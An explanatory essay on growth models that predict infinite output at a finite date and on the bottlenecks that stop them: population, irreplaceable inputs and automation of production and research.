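# Limits on accelerating economic growth: which bottleneck stops a finite-time singularity

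## How growth can reach infinity at a finite date

In some models of economic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Each doubling of output then takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real economy can do this, because some input must run short first or take longer to renew than the model allows. Possible limits include how fast people have children, the tasks machines cannot do, the time research takes, the supply of energy, the heat the Earth can shed and the speed of light. These limits differ in how large an economy they allow and how fast they let it grow, and doublings give a common unit for comparing them.

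### What it is that doubles

The size of the world economy here means gross world product (GWP), the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines GDP as the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Counting only final goods avoids counting the flour in a loaf twice. GDP excludes unpaid work, so a loaf adds to it if the baker sells it but not if the baker makes it for the family. GDP also makes no deduction for ageing machines or the depletion of natural resources, as FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)* notes for the World Bank's world series.

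To count doublings, economists have to remove inflation, which would otherwise double the figure without any extra production. They also have to convert each country's output to a common currency. Market exchange rates undervalue output in poor countries, where haircuts and other services not traded across borders are cheap. Economists can instead use purchasing-power parity, the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods costs the same everywhere. *Purchasing Power Parity* (Callen 2018) puts the ratio between the two rates at 2 to 4 for many developing countries. The choice of rate affects measured world growth because it changes the weight given to faster-growing countries.

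No national accounts exist for the distant past, so Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a series by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of output per person. It runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, at 1990 prices. That is about 15.5 doublings in 12,000 years, the last of which took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The early figures are rough, and even the modern ones depend on convention. Brad DeLong, who compiled an earlier series, added an extra quadrupling, or two doublings, between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left it out because goods also improved before 1800 and nobody can say by how much.

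### Constant and shrinking doubling times

An economy that grows at a constant rate g doubles every 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the IMF's October 2026 figures for world growth as 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At those rates, the world economy would double in roughly 20, 22 and 20 years.

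An economy with a constant growth rate grows exponentially. If it doubles every 20 years, it is about a thousand times larger after 200 years and a million times larger after 400. It grows without limit, but its size is finite on every date, because infinitely many 20-year doublings would take forever.

Hyperbolic growth is different. Here the growth rate rises as a power of the economy's size:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

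In this equation y is the size of the economy, t is time, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the economy's size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is 0, size doesn't affect the growth rate, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. For any B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last.

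Starting from size y₀, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The expression in the large brackets starts out positive and falls in a straight line as time passes. When it hits zero, y is infinite, because a negative power of zero is infinite. That happens at

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

Since s·y₀^B is today's growth rate, the formula gives a singularity in 1/(B × today's growth rate) years. At 3% growth and B = 0.5, that is about 67 years.

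The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive B, however small, produces a singularity. A smaller B only postpones the date. If the next doubling takes 20 years, the singularity is 40 years away with B = 1 and about 300 years away with B = 0.1. But if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, growth eventually outpaces every exponential but never reaches a singularity, as the philosopher Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

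### How infinitely many doublings fit into 68 years

Growth can reach infinity at a finite date if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would finish within four years.

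Hyperbolic growth always produces a series of this kind. With B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 20 years, it and all later doublings together take 20/(1 − 0.707), or about 68 years.

| Doubling | Years it takes | Size of the economy afterwards (today = 1) | Years left until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0 | 2 | 48.3 |
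| 2nd | 14.1 | 4 | 34.1 |
| 3rd | 10.0 | 8 | 24.1 |
| 5th | 5.0 | 32 | 12.1 |
| 7th | 2.5 | 128 | 6.0 |
| 9th | 1.25 | 512 | 3.0 |
| 10th | 0.88 | 1,024 | 2.1 |
| 20th | 0.03 (10 days) | about 1 million | 0.07 (24 days) |

For decades, hyperbolic growth looks much like ordinary exponential growth. After 20 years, the hyperbolic economy is the same size as an exponential one with a 20-year doubling time, and after 34 years it is only about a quarter larger. But after nine doublings, the doubling time drops below one year, and all the remaining doublings take about three years in total.

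Based on the IMF's figures, the next doubling could realistically take 20 years, though three years of growth between 3.1% and 3.5% are no sign of acceleration. B = 0.5 is close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimates from the historical series. The value 0.5 also follows from a very simple model of an economy. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a companion essay (Roodman, 2020), starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Suppose that reinvestment doubles all four over a generation. Twice as many workers, factories and skills produce twice the output, and better technology doubles it again, because everyone can use the same idea at once without using it up. Output is now 4, so reinvestment is four times as large as before. Each input then rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. After one more generation, each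 input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764.

Output in this example is the square of the inputs, and the inputs grow in proportion to output. If x is the amount of each input, then y = x² and dx/dt = k·x² for some constant k. So dy/dt = 2x·dx/dt = 2k·y^1.5, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.5. Textbook growth models avoid hyperbolic growth by assumption. In Robert Solow's standard model, labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model, so technology does not improve any faster in a richer economy.

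### What the infinity means

Solow joked about such equations, in a line Roodman quotes, that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Ord is not sure that any researcher who works with these models expects the infinity to happen.

The usual interpretation of a finite-time singularity comes from physics, where singularities appear in the equations for fluids and black holes. Johansen and Sornette call them "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that are absent from reality but signal a change of regime. Some factor that was left out of the equation because it was negligible when the economy was small must become dominant before the singular date, so the model stops being true by that date at the latest.

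Roodman suggests that the model leaves out three things that could matter. Its calculus treats innovation as a continuous flow of tiny steps that reach everyone instantly, whereas real inventions come in discrete jumps and take time to spread. (The four-input economy above moves in steps of a generation, so its output becomes enormous but never infinite.) The model also fixes the shares of output that people consume and invest, although people would surely change their behaviour in an economy that doubled every month. Finally, it ignores the flow of usable energy from the Sun and the Earth's interior, on which all production depends.

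The change of regime may not be gentle. When Roodman added slowly renewing natural resources that production depletes, the simulated economy still took off, but the take-off exhausted the resources and output crashed to nearly zero. We therefore cannot infer from a singularity in a simplified model whether growth will level off, settle into a steady pace or collapse. The model can still be useful before that point. If the economy in the table left its curve three years before the singularity, the equation would still have been right for 65 years and nine doublings. Ord makes the same argument for models of AI progress, where a curve that fits only briefly may still cover a very large range of capability.

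### Size limits and speed limits

An input can stop the acceleration by capping either how large the economy gets or how fast it grows.

A size limit is the largest economy that a given input allows. Counted in doublings from today,

doublings available = log₂(largest size / present size)

If an input can support an economy a thousand times its present size, the economy can double ten times before it levels off, and each further tenfold increase in that limit adds 3.3 doublings. Johansen and Sornette use the logistic equation to show when a plateau occurs. In this equation, growth slows as a population nears the carrying capacity of its environment. If the capacity is fixed, the population levels off. If inventions raise the capacity faster than the population grows, growth becomes hyperbolic.

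Growth slows before the economy reaches its limit. If the hyperbolic growth rate is multiplied by the share of room still left, as in the logistic equation, then with B = 0.5 the resulting rate peaks when the economy is a third of its final size. The last one and a half doublings are therefore slower than under the hyperbolic formula alone.

A speed limit is the shortest doubling time that an input allows. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, for example, puts the doubling time of a fully automated economy at roughly one year. Because hyperbolic growth shortens the doubling time by a constant factor, the number of doublings before the economy reaches such a limit is

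doublings until the speed limit binds = log₂(present doubling time / shortest doubling time) / B

With B = 0.5, the doubling time falls from 20 years to one after log₂(20)/0.5, or 8.6, doublings, which agrees with the table. With B = 0.25, this takes 17 doublings. The exponent determines how quickly growth speeds up, but it doesn't affect how many doublings a size limit allows.

If there is a minimum time in which output can double, growth continues exponentially once it reaches that limit. Ord expects this pattern if each round of AI research has a minimum duration. A cap on the absolute amount that the economy can add each year restricts growth more, because output then rises in a straight line and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

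If several limits apply, growth first reaches the one that is the fewest doublings away. An economy limited to a million times its current size has 20 doublings left. If it also cannot double in less than a year, growth accelerates for about 65 years, continues at one doubling a year for another 11, and flattens out after about 76 years. If the minimum doubling time is instead five years, the acceleration ends after four doublings, in year 51, and the economy reaches its size limit in year 131.

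Size limits have much less effect on timing as long as nothing limits how fast the economy grows. On the hyperbolic path in the table, the economy reaches a thousand times its present size after 66 years and a million times after 68, so a size limit a thousand times higher allows about two more years of growth.

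## The limit that has already been met: human population growth

Human population growth has already stopped being hyperbolic. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population on that day was about 8.3 billion. Growth had been slowing since the late 1960s, mainly because people were having fewer children.

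### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster and colleagues started from a difference between people and other animals. Animals that cannot communicate compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. People can share what they know and act together, so a larger population might be more productive per head and grow faster. To test this they used 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, as Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The best fit was

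population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent B of about 1, so each doubling takes half the remaining time. The typical error was about 7% over two thousand years. The team estimated that Charlemagne could have used the same equation to predict the final date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

The choice of 13 November 2026 as the exact day was partly a joke. The fit gave late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

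The table compares the curve with the actual population. The figures for 1960 to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the 2023 figure from Yakovenko, and the 2024 figure from Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), which reports United Nations (UN) estimates. The last figure assumes growth of just under 1% a year after 2024.

| Date | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
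|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

For three decades, world population was ahead of the equation's forecast. In 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Anyone judging the equation by its record in 1990 would have had good reason to trust it.

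### More people, more ideas, more people

The 1960 equation had little basis in economics. Kremer, an economist, derived nearly the same equation from two assumptions, one about inventors and one about food.

Suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas. Since everyone can use every idea, technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to population, p:

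growth rate of A = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. Better technology raises output, but the amount of land stays the same, so extra workers add less and less:

output = A·p^α

with α below 1. Kremer then adds the assumption of Thomas Malthus that population grows whenever income per person is above a certain level, and shrinks when it is below. Better farming makes people richer for a while, they raise more children, and crowding brings income back down. In the long run all of the gain goes into a larger population. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people. Putting the steps together gives

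growth rate of p = g·p / (1 − α)

The population growth rate is proportional to population, so B is 1 and the model has a finite-time singularity. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of raising it by the same percentage, B is about two-thirds and the model still has a singularity.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. In these estimates, growth rises from about 0.0003% a year, a doubling every 230,000 years, to 2% a year in the 1960s. Growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and a straight line through the data accounted for 92% of the variation. The slope was almost the same when Kremer used only the data after 200 BCE.

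Modern countries are a poor test of the theory because ideas cross borders. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it can use inventions from everywhere. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with each other before modern times. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change, as the model predicts. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on the shape of a single series of world data.

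### Where the loop broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to the level technology can support, but real populations have a maximum growth rate. While technology improves slowly, population can keep up, and income per person stays near the Malthusian level. As the population grows, technology improves faster, until population can no longer keep up even at its maximum growth rate. From then on, income per person rises.

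Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists: parents with higher wages give up more income for the time they spend on children, parents spend more on education, and women's earnings rise relative to men's. Extra output then raises incomes instead of adding people, so it no longer feeds back into population growth. Kremer's fuller model therefore predicts that population growth will peak and decline without famine or environmental collapse.

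World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Roodman notes. Von Foerster and colleagues' 1960 curve implied growth of 2.1% by about 1980, 3.3% by 1997 and 10% by 2017. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* gives an average of 3.3 children per woman for 1990 and 2.3 for 2024, with more than half of all countries below 2.1 children per woman. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just above two children, but families reached roughly that size without a world authority to set it.

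The UN expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, a third of a doubling from its 2024 level. Such forecasts change. UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) describes a peak this century as likely, but ten years earlier the UN put the chance at around 30%.

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, expects the peak much sooner. He plots 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line heading for zero. From about 1800 to 2000 the data follow such a line, which would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. Near the end, his replacement curve is approximately

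population = 263 billion / √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 makes little difference, and the curve is almost the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people instead of going to infinity. It then falls as quickly as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

This forecast already looks too low. The UN estimate for 2024 was within about 1% of the predicted maximum, and even the slightly lower World Bank figures that Yakovenko uses have probably passed it by now. The curve describes the slowdown since 2000 well, but its symmetry comes from a formula borrowed from quantum physics rather than from data on births.

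### How fast people could multiply

Even if birth rates had not fallen, reproduction would have limited how fast the population could grow. At the highest rate on record for the whole world, 2.1% a year, population doubles in 33 years. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the populations of nine countries, including Angola, Niger and Somalia, will double in 30 years. The population of the United States, including immigrants, grew by 2.9% a year in the 1820s, fast enough to double in 24 years. In an extreme case where every woman raises ten children to adulthood and generations are 28 years apart, the population grows fivefold each generation and doubles every 12 years.

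Output can grow faster than population because technology improves too. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer considers a version of the model in which each percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. Steady technological progress then requires a growing population, and technology grows at a fixed multiple of the population growth rate. In Kremer's example, technology grows 2% a year and population 1%, so the multiple is 2. Population growth also adds workers, which raises output growth by two-thirds of the population growth rate when α is two-thirds. Output therefore grows 2⅔ times as fast as population.

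| Population | Growth per year | Population doubles in | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1968 | 2.1% | 33 years | 12 years |
| Nine fast-growing countries, 2024–2054 | 2.3% | 30 years | 11 years |
| United States, 1820s | 2.9% | 24 years | 9 years |
| Ten surviving children per woman | 5.7% | 12 years | 4.5 years |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the multiple of 2 comes from one pair of round numbers. But no plausible value of the multiple would let an economy that depends on human inventors double every month. With a constant population, technological progress in this version of the model slows towards zero unless machines replace people in the loop.

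### Roodman's 2047

Economic growth could still accelerate as population growth slows, because a smaller, richer population may still produce more ideas. Roodman therefore fitted the hyperbolic equation to his long series for gross world product. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026.

Roodman's model adds chance to the equation. At every moment the economy grows at a rate that depends on its size, minus some depreciation, plus or minus a random shock. Shocks have lasting effects. For example, an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel also delays everything that follows from it. The mathematics is related to the formulas traders use to price stock options. Roodman hoped that adding randomness would let some simulated histories escape the singularity.

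He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In his model, starting from the world economy of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The probability that this never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

That tiny probability assumes the model's equation is correct, and Roodman's own checks suggest that the equation leaves out a good deal. When he fitted the model only to earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90% of the simulated paths, and growth since 1990 was lower than predicted. The predicted date also depends on the data used. Extending the series back to a million BCE gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the data after 1950 are ten-yearly or annual. Applying the same method to population alone gives 2175.

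Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable over the long run than standard growth theory implies, and that forecasters who expect steady growth of 2.5% or less should give more weight to both a great acceleration and a collapse. He considers AI the most plausible route to an acceleration. He does not forecast infinite output in 2047, or claim to know whether the slowdown of recent decades is permanent.

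The slowdown has continued so far. If growth had followed a smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, it would now be nearly 9%, compared with the IMF's figure of 3.1% for 2026.

### Does history show a hyperbola at all?

Critics argue that the long acceleration may be an artefact of bad data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found clear evidence that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but almost none that this continued an older trend. A single jump from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

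The weakest point is the period around the year 1. Standard estimates show faster growth between then and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but if the estimate for year 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the difference could disappear. One database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for that date. He tested for a general bias by scaling all the early figures up or down together, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, but this does not test for a mistake about one period.

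In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for those 1,500 years are too noisy to use. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration, because growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and because a model with several separate jumps has more numbers to adjust. Roodman, also replying to Garfinkel, pointed out that much of the criticism concerns Kremer's B of 1, whereas any B above 0 leads to a singularity. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a separate estimate equivalent to a B of 0.5 to 0.75, though it has to rely on similar historical data.

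Yakovenko's results give Garfinkel some support. No single hyperbola fits all of Yakovenko's population data. One fits until about 1700, but then the pace of growth roughly quadruples, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

Another objection is that growth in the richest economies has long been steady. US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no sign of hyperbolic growth. Jones proposed that population growth explains this steadiness, but Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7% over the same two centuries. This is weaker evidence against Jones than it seems, because Americans also use ideas from abroad, and world population growth was rising for most of that time.

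World output has not accelerated recently either. According to a comment quoted in *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and has doubled three times since. With B = 0.55, an economy eight times as large should grow about three times as fast, at 19% a year. Instead, its growth rate has roughly halved. This evidence does not depend on ancient censuses, and it is the best reason to think the old loop no longer works.

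*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) offers an alternative to the hyperbola. It describes history as three phases of exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. The economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. The model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, but the model also has more adjustable parameters.

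In Hanson's model, the doubling time is constant within each phase, so there is no singularity. But if a fourth phase speeds growth up by as much as the earlier ones did, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson has only a few past transitions to extrapolate from. He also expected the industrial phase to become dominant around 2020, with doubling times falling from about 15 years towards six, but they have instead lengthened to about 22.

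Roodman adds that growth in phases does not necessarily avoid the singularity. If each new phase is a hundred times faster than the last and begins after a similar number of doublings, the phases keep getting shorter and infinitely many fit into a finite time, so Hanson's model avoids a singularity only if there is a last phase.

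## What one scarce input does to runaway growth

Population growth no longer speeds the economy up, but machines that could do people's work might, because factories can build machines faster than families can raise children. A single scarce input could still prevent a singularity, depending on how easily other inputs can replace it and how fast its own supply grows. An input that nothing can replace stops the singularity even if it makes up only a small part of today's costs, while a partly replaceable one may only slow growth.

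### Why growth explodes if machines can do all the work

Roodman's four-input economy has what economists call increasing returns. Doubling every input more than doubles output, because better technology adds to the gain from extra workers and factories.

Today, investment can double the number of machines but not the number of people. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, labour would become an accumulable input, one that grows when people reinvest output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) recounts Tom Davidson's 2021 argument that this could bring back the increasing returns behind the acceleration of earlier centuries.

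Ideas are getting harder to find. By one estimate for the US economy, 1% more research input eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%, so doubling research input raises it by about a quarter. In a fully automated economy, doubling the number of machines would double output, and the productivity gain from doubling research as well would bring output to about 2.5 times its original level.

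If x is the quantity of machines, output is y = x^1.32. Reinvestment makes x grow in proportion to y, so dy/dt is proportional to y^1.24, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 0.24. Each doubling takes 85% as long as the one before, compared with 68% for Roodman's B of 0.55.

Some inputs can stay fixed without preventing runaway growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth is hyperbolic as long as 1% more machines, without any new ideas, raises output by more than 0.68%. Land and other fixed inputs could therefore make up almost a third of production costs without preventing it.

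Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider widespread automation followed by such growth about as likely as not. They warn against high confidence, partly because they apply growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### How much of the work machines must do

Growth can also explode while people still do some of the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), derived a condition for this, but the economist Philip Trammell found a mistake in their proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a new proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The model has an equation for output and two more for the growth of capital and ideas:

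Y = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

dK/dt = i·Y − δ·K

dA/dt = K^β · S^λ · A^φ

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of workers and S is human research effort. L and S stay constant. A fraction i of output goes into new capital, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. The exponents have these meanings:

- α is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more capital. It also stands for the share of production tasks that machines do.
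- β is the same for research.
- σ is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more ideas. Economists also use this letter for the elasticity of substitution, which is a different quantity.
- λ is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises with 1% more human research effort. It doesn't affect the condition, because that effort is constant.
- φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Above zero, they make discovery easier. Below zero, they make it harder, for instance because researchers have already found the easy ideas. The model requires φ to be below 1.

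Output becomes infinite at a finite date if

[σ/(1−α)] · [β/(1−φ)] > 1

The left-hand side measures the strength of the feedback loop between ideas and capital. With 1% more ideas, the capital stock ends up σ/(1−α)% larger, because the extra output funds more capital, which produces more output. With 1% more capital, the stock of ideas ends up β/(1−φ)% larger. If the product of these two ratios is above 1, each pass through the loop produces a larger percentage gain than the last. If it equals 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, growth fades.

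The proof replaces capital and ideas with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving out wear and tear, the system becomes

dk/dt = c₁·a^n and da/dt = c₂·k^m

where n = σ/(1−φ), m = β/(1−α), and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The product m·n is the loop strength. Combining the two equations shows that once a is large enough, it grows at least as fast as a constant times a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1). This is the hyperbolic equation if η is above 1, which is true exactly when m·n is above 1. Wear and tear cannot prevent the singularity, because it rises only in proportion to k while the feedback grows faster.

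For an economy like today's, α and β might be 0.35, roughly capital's share of income in the United States. Setting σ to 0.65 makes 1% more ideas as valuable as 1% more workers, and φ = −2 is close to the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use. The loop strength is then (0.65/0.65) × (0.35/3), or 0.12, far too low for a singularity. If machines do more of the tasks in both production and research and nothing else changes, the loop strength passes 1 when they do about 82% of both and reaches 4.1 when they do 95%.

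| Loop strength | Machines do 35% of research | Machines do 95% of research |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do 35% of production | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Machines do 95% of production | 1.5 | 4.1 |

In this example, automating research alone is not enough for runaway growth, because the loop strength would be only 0.33 even with no human researchers. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of growth models. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. If φ were above zero, however, fully automating research would be enough.

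Growth can accelerate slowly even with a loop strength of 4.1. Close to the singularity, output in that example grows with B of about 0.11, so each doubling takes 92% as long as the last. At that pace, the doubling time falls from 20 years to one after 38 doublings.

The example also keeps σ at 0.65 as machines take over, which assumes that new ideas improve machines as well as workers. If ideas made only the remaining workers more productive, σ would fall to 0.05 and the loop strength to 0.32.

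### Replaceable, growing and fixed inputs

In Jones's model, output can become infinite even if 5% of production tasks depend on a fixed number of workers, because enough extra machines can always make up for the missing workers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, producers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. Jones's equations fix σ at 1, a case known as Cobb-Douglas.

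A more general production function allows any constant elasticity:

Y = [s·F^ρ + (1−s)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

X is the supply of the scarce input and F is the supply of all other inputs, both relative to today. Y is output relative to today, and s is the share of today's costs that goes to the other inputs. In the table, the scarce input accounts for 5% of today's costs and its supply never changes.

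| Other inputs (today = 1) | Output, σ = 2 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Scarce input's share of costs, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 91 | 79 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 906 | 708 | 19.6 | 98% |
| 1 million | 903,000 | 501,000 | 20.0 | almost 100% |

If σ is 1 or more, the fixed input slows growth but does not stop it, and the rest of the feedback loop determines whether there is a singularity. If σ is below 1, the scarce input is essential, and its fixed supply caps output. In this example, output can never exceed 20 times today's level, or 4.3 doublings, however many machines the economy builds.

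An essential input that grows at a steady rate eventually caps the growth rate of output. If the input's supply rises by 2% a year, the ceiling on output also rises by 2% a year. Output can grow faster than that while it catches up with the ceiling, but afterwards it doubles only every 35 years. A model that predicts a finite-time singularity therefore fails once an irreducible input dominates, and the date of failure depends on how long that input's share of costs takes to approach 100%.

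Aghion and colleagues call such tasks weak links. Computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Power plants became only modestly more efficient over the same period, and thermodynamics leaves them little room to improve. If energy or physical work is essential, output depends more on progress in those areas than on progress in computing.

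The same applies to an AI system that improves itself ever faster. Its intelligence could explode without an explosion in output if physical tasks are essential and physical laws limit how productive they can become. If the system could keep finding better ways to do physical tasks, output would explode as well.

### How much free tasks can add

The production function also gives the exact size of the ceiling. Suppose that tasks with a share s of today's costs become free, so that the economy can do unlimited amounts of them, while the supply of every other input stays the same. F goes to infinity. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so F^ρ goes to zero and only the second term is left:

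Y = (1−s)^(1/ρ) = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If half of all costs disappear and σ is 0.5, output doubles once. The next table gives the number of doublings for other values.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 21 |
| 95% | 1.1 | 4.3 | 17 | 39 |

The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters at least as much as the share of work that machines take over. Automating tasks that make up 95% of costs, so that they become free, roughly doubles output if σ is 0.2, while doing the same for half of costs doubles output nine times if σ is 0.9. The formula understates the gain if workers move from the free tasks to the remaining ones.

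### Evidence on the elasticity

The evidence is mixed on whether σ is above or below 1. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017 draft of an article published in 2021), Nordhaus finds that the economy-wide elasticity between capital and labour is too close to 1 to tell. The elasticity between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs seems to be above 1, though for equipment it may have dropped below 1 since 2000.

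US consumer spending suggests that people cannot easily substitute one good for another. Across 89 categories of consumption since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a high elasticity (σ = 1.25), a constant workforce and information capital whose productivity rises by 10% a year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Capital eventually receives almost all income, but wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80.

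In this weaker kind of singularity, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date because the productivity of capital improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, and they call infinite output at a finite date Type II. They derive a Type I explosion by assuming that all production is automated and technology improves steadily. For practical purposes, Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

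Nordhaus then ran six tests on US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but 20% growth is about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive, but 20% growth is more than a century away |
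| Hidden productivity growth outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near. The tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an explosion by 2015, but they are less useful as a forecast because the two dates come from extending slow trends. In the worked example above, the loop strength rises from 0.12 to 4.1 as machines take over more tasks, and this need not happen at the pace of earlier decades. The measured elasticity also may not apply to machines that replace workers, because past data mostly cover machines that helped them.

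### When automation keeps spreading

Human labour is an irreducible input only as long as machines cannot take over the tasks that remain. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which σ is below 1 and machines take over a fixed fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. The same workforce then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so the labour available for each one grows. Without any other technological progress, output growth settles at

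growth rate = θ/(1−σ)

If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.5, the economy grows by 2% a year. Machines eventually do almost every task, but people still do the tasks that limit output, so in the simulation they earn around two-thirds of all income. Automating research in the same gradual way also produces steady growth. If θ is high enough relative to the investment rate, labour stops being the bottleneck, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build machines.

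*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how the pace of automation depends on economic activity. Doing a task produces data as a by-product, and the data make machines better at that task. Machines take over a task once they are cheaper than workers. If the amount of capital is fixed, automation eventually slows, and people keep a long tail of tasks that machines could do only at a higher cost.

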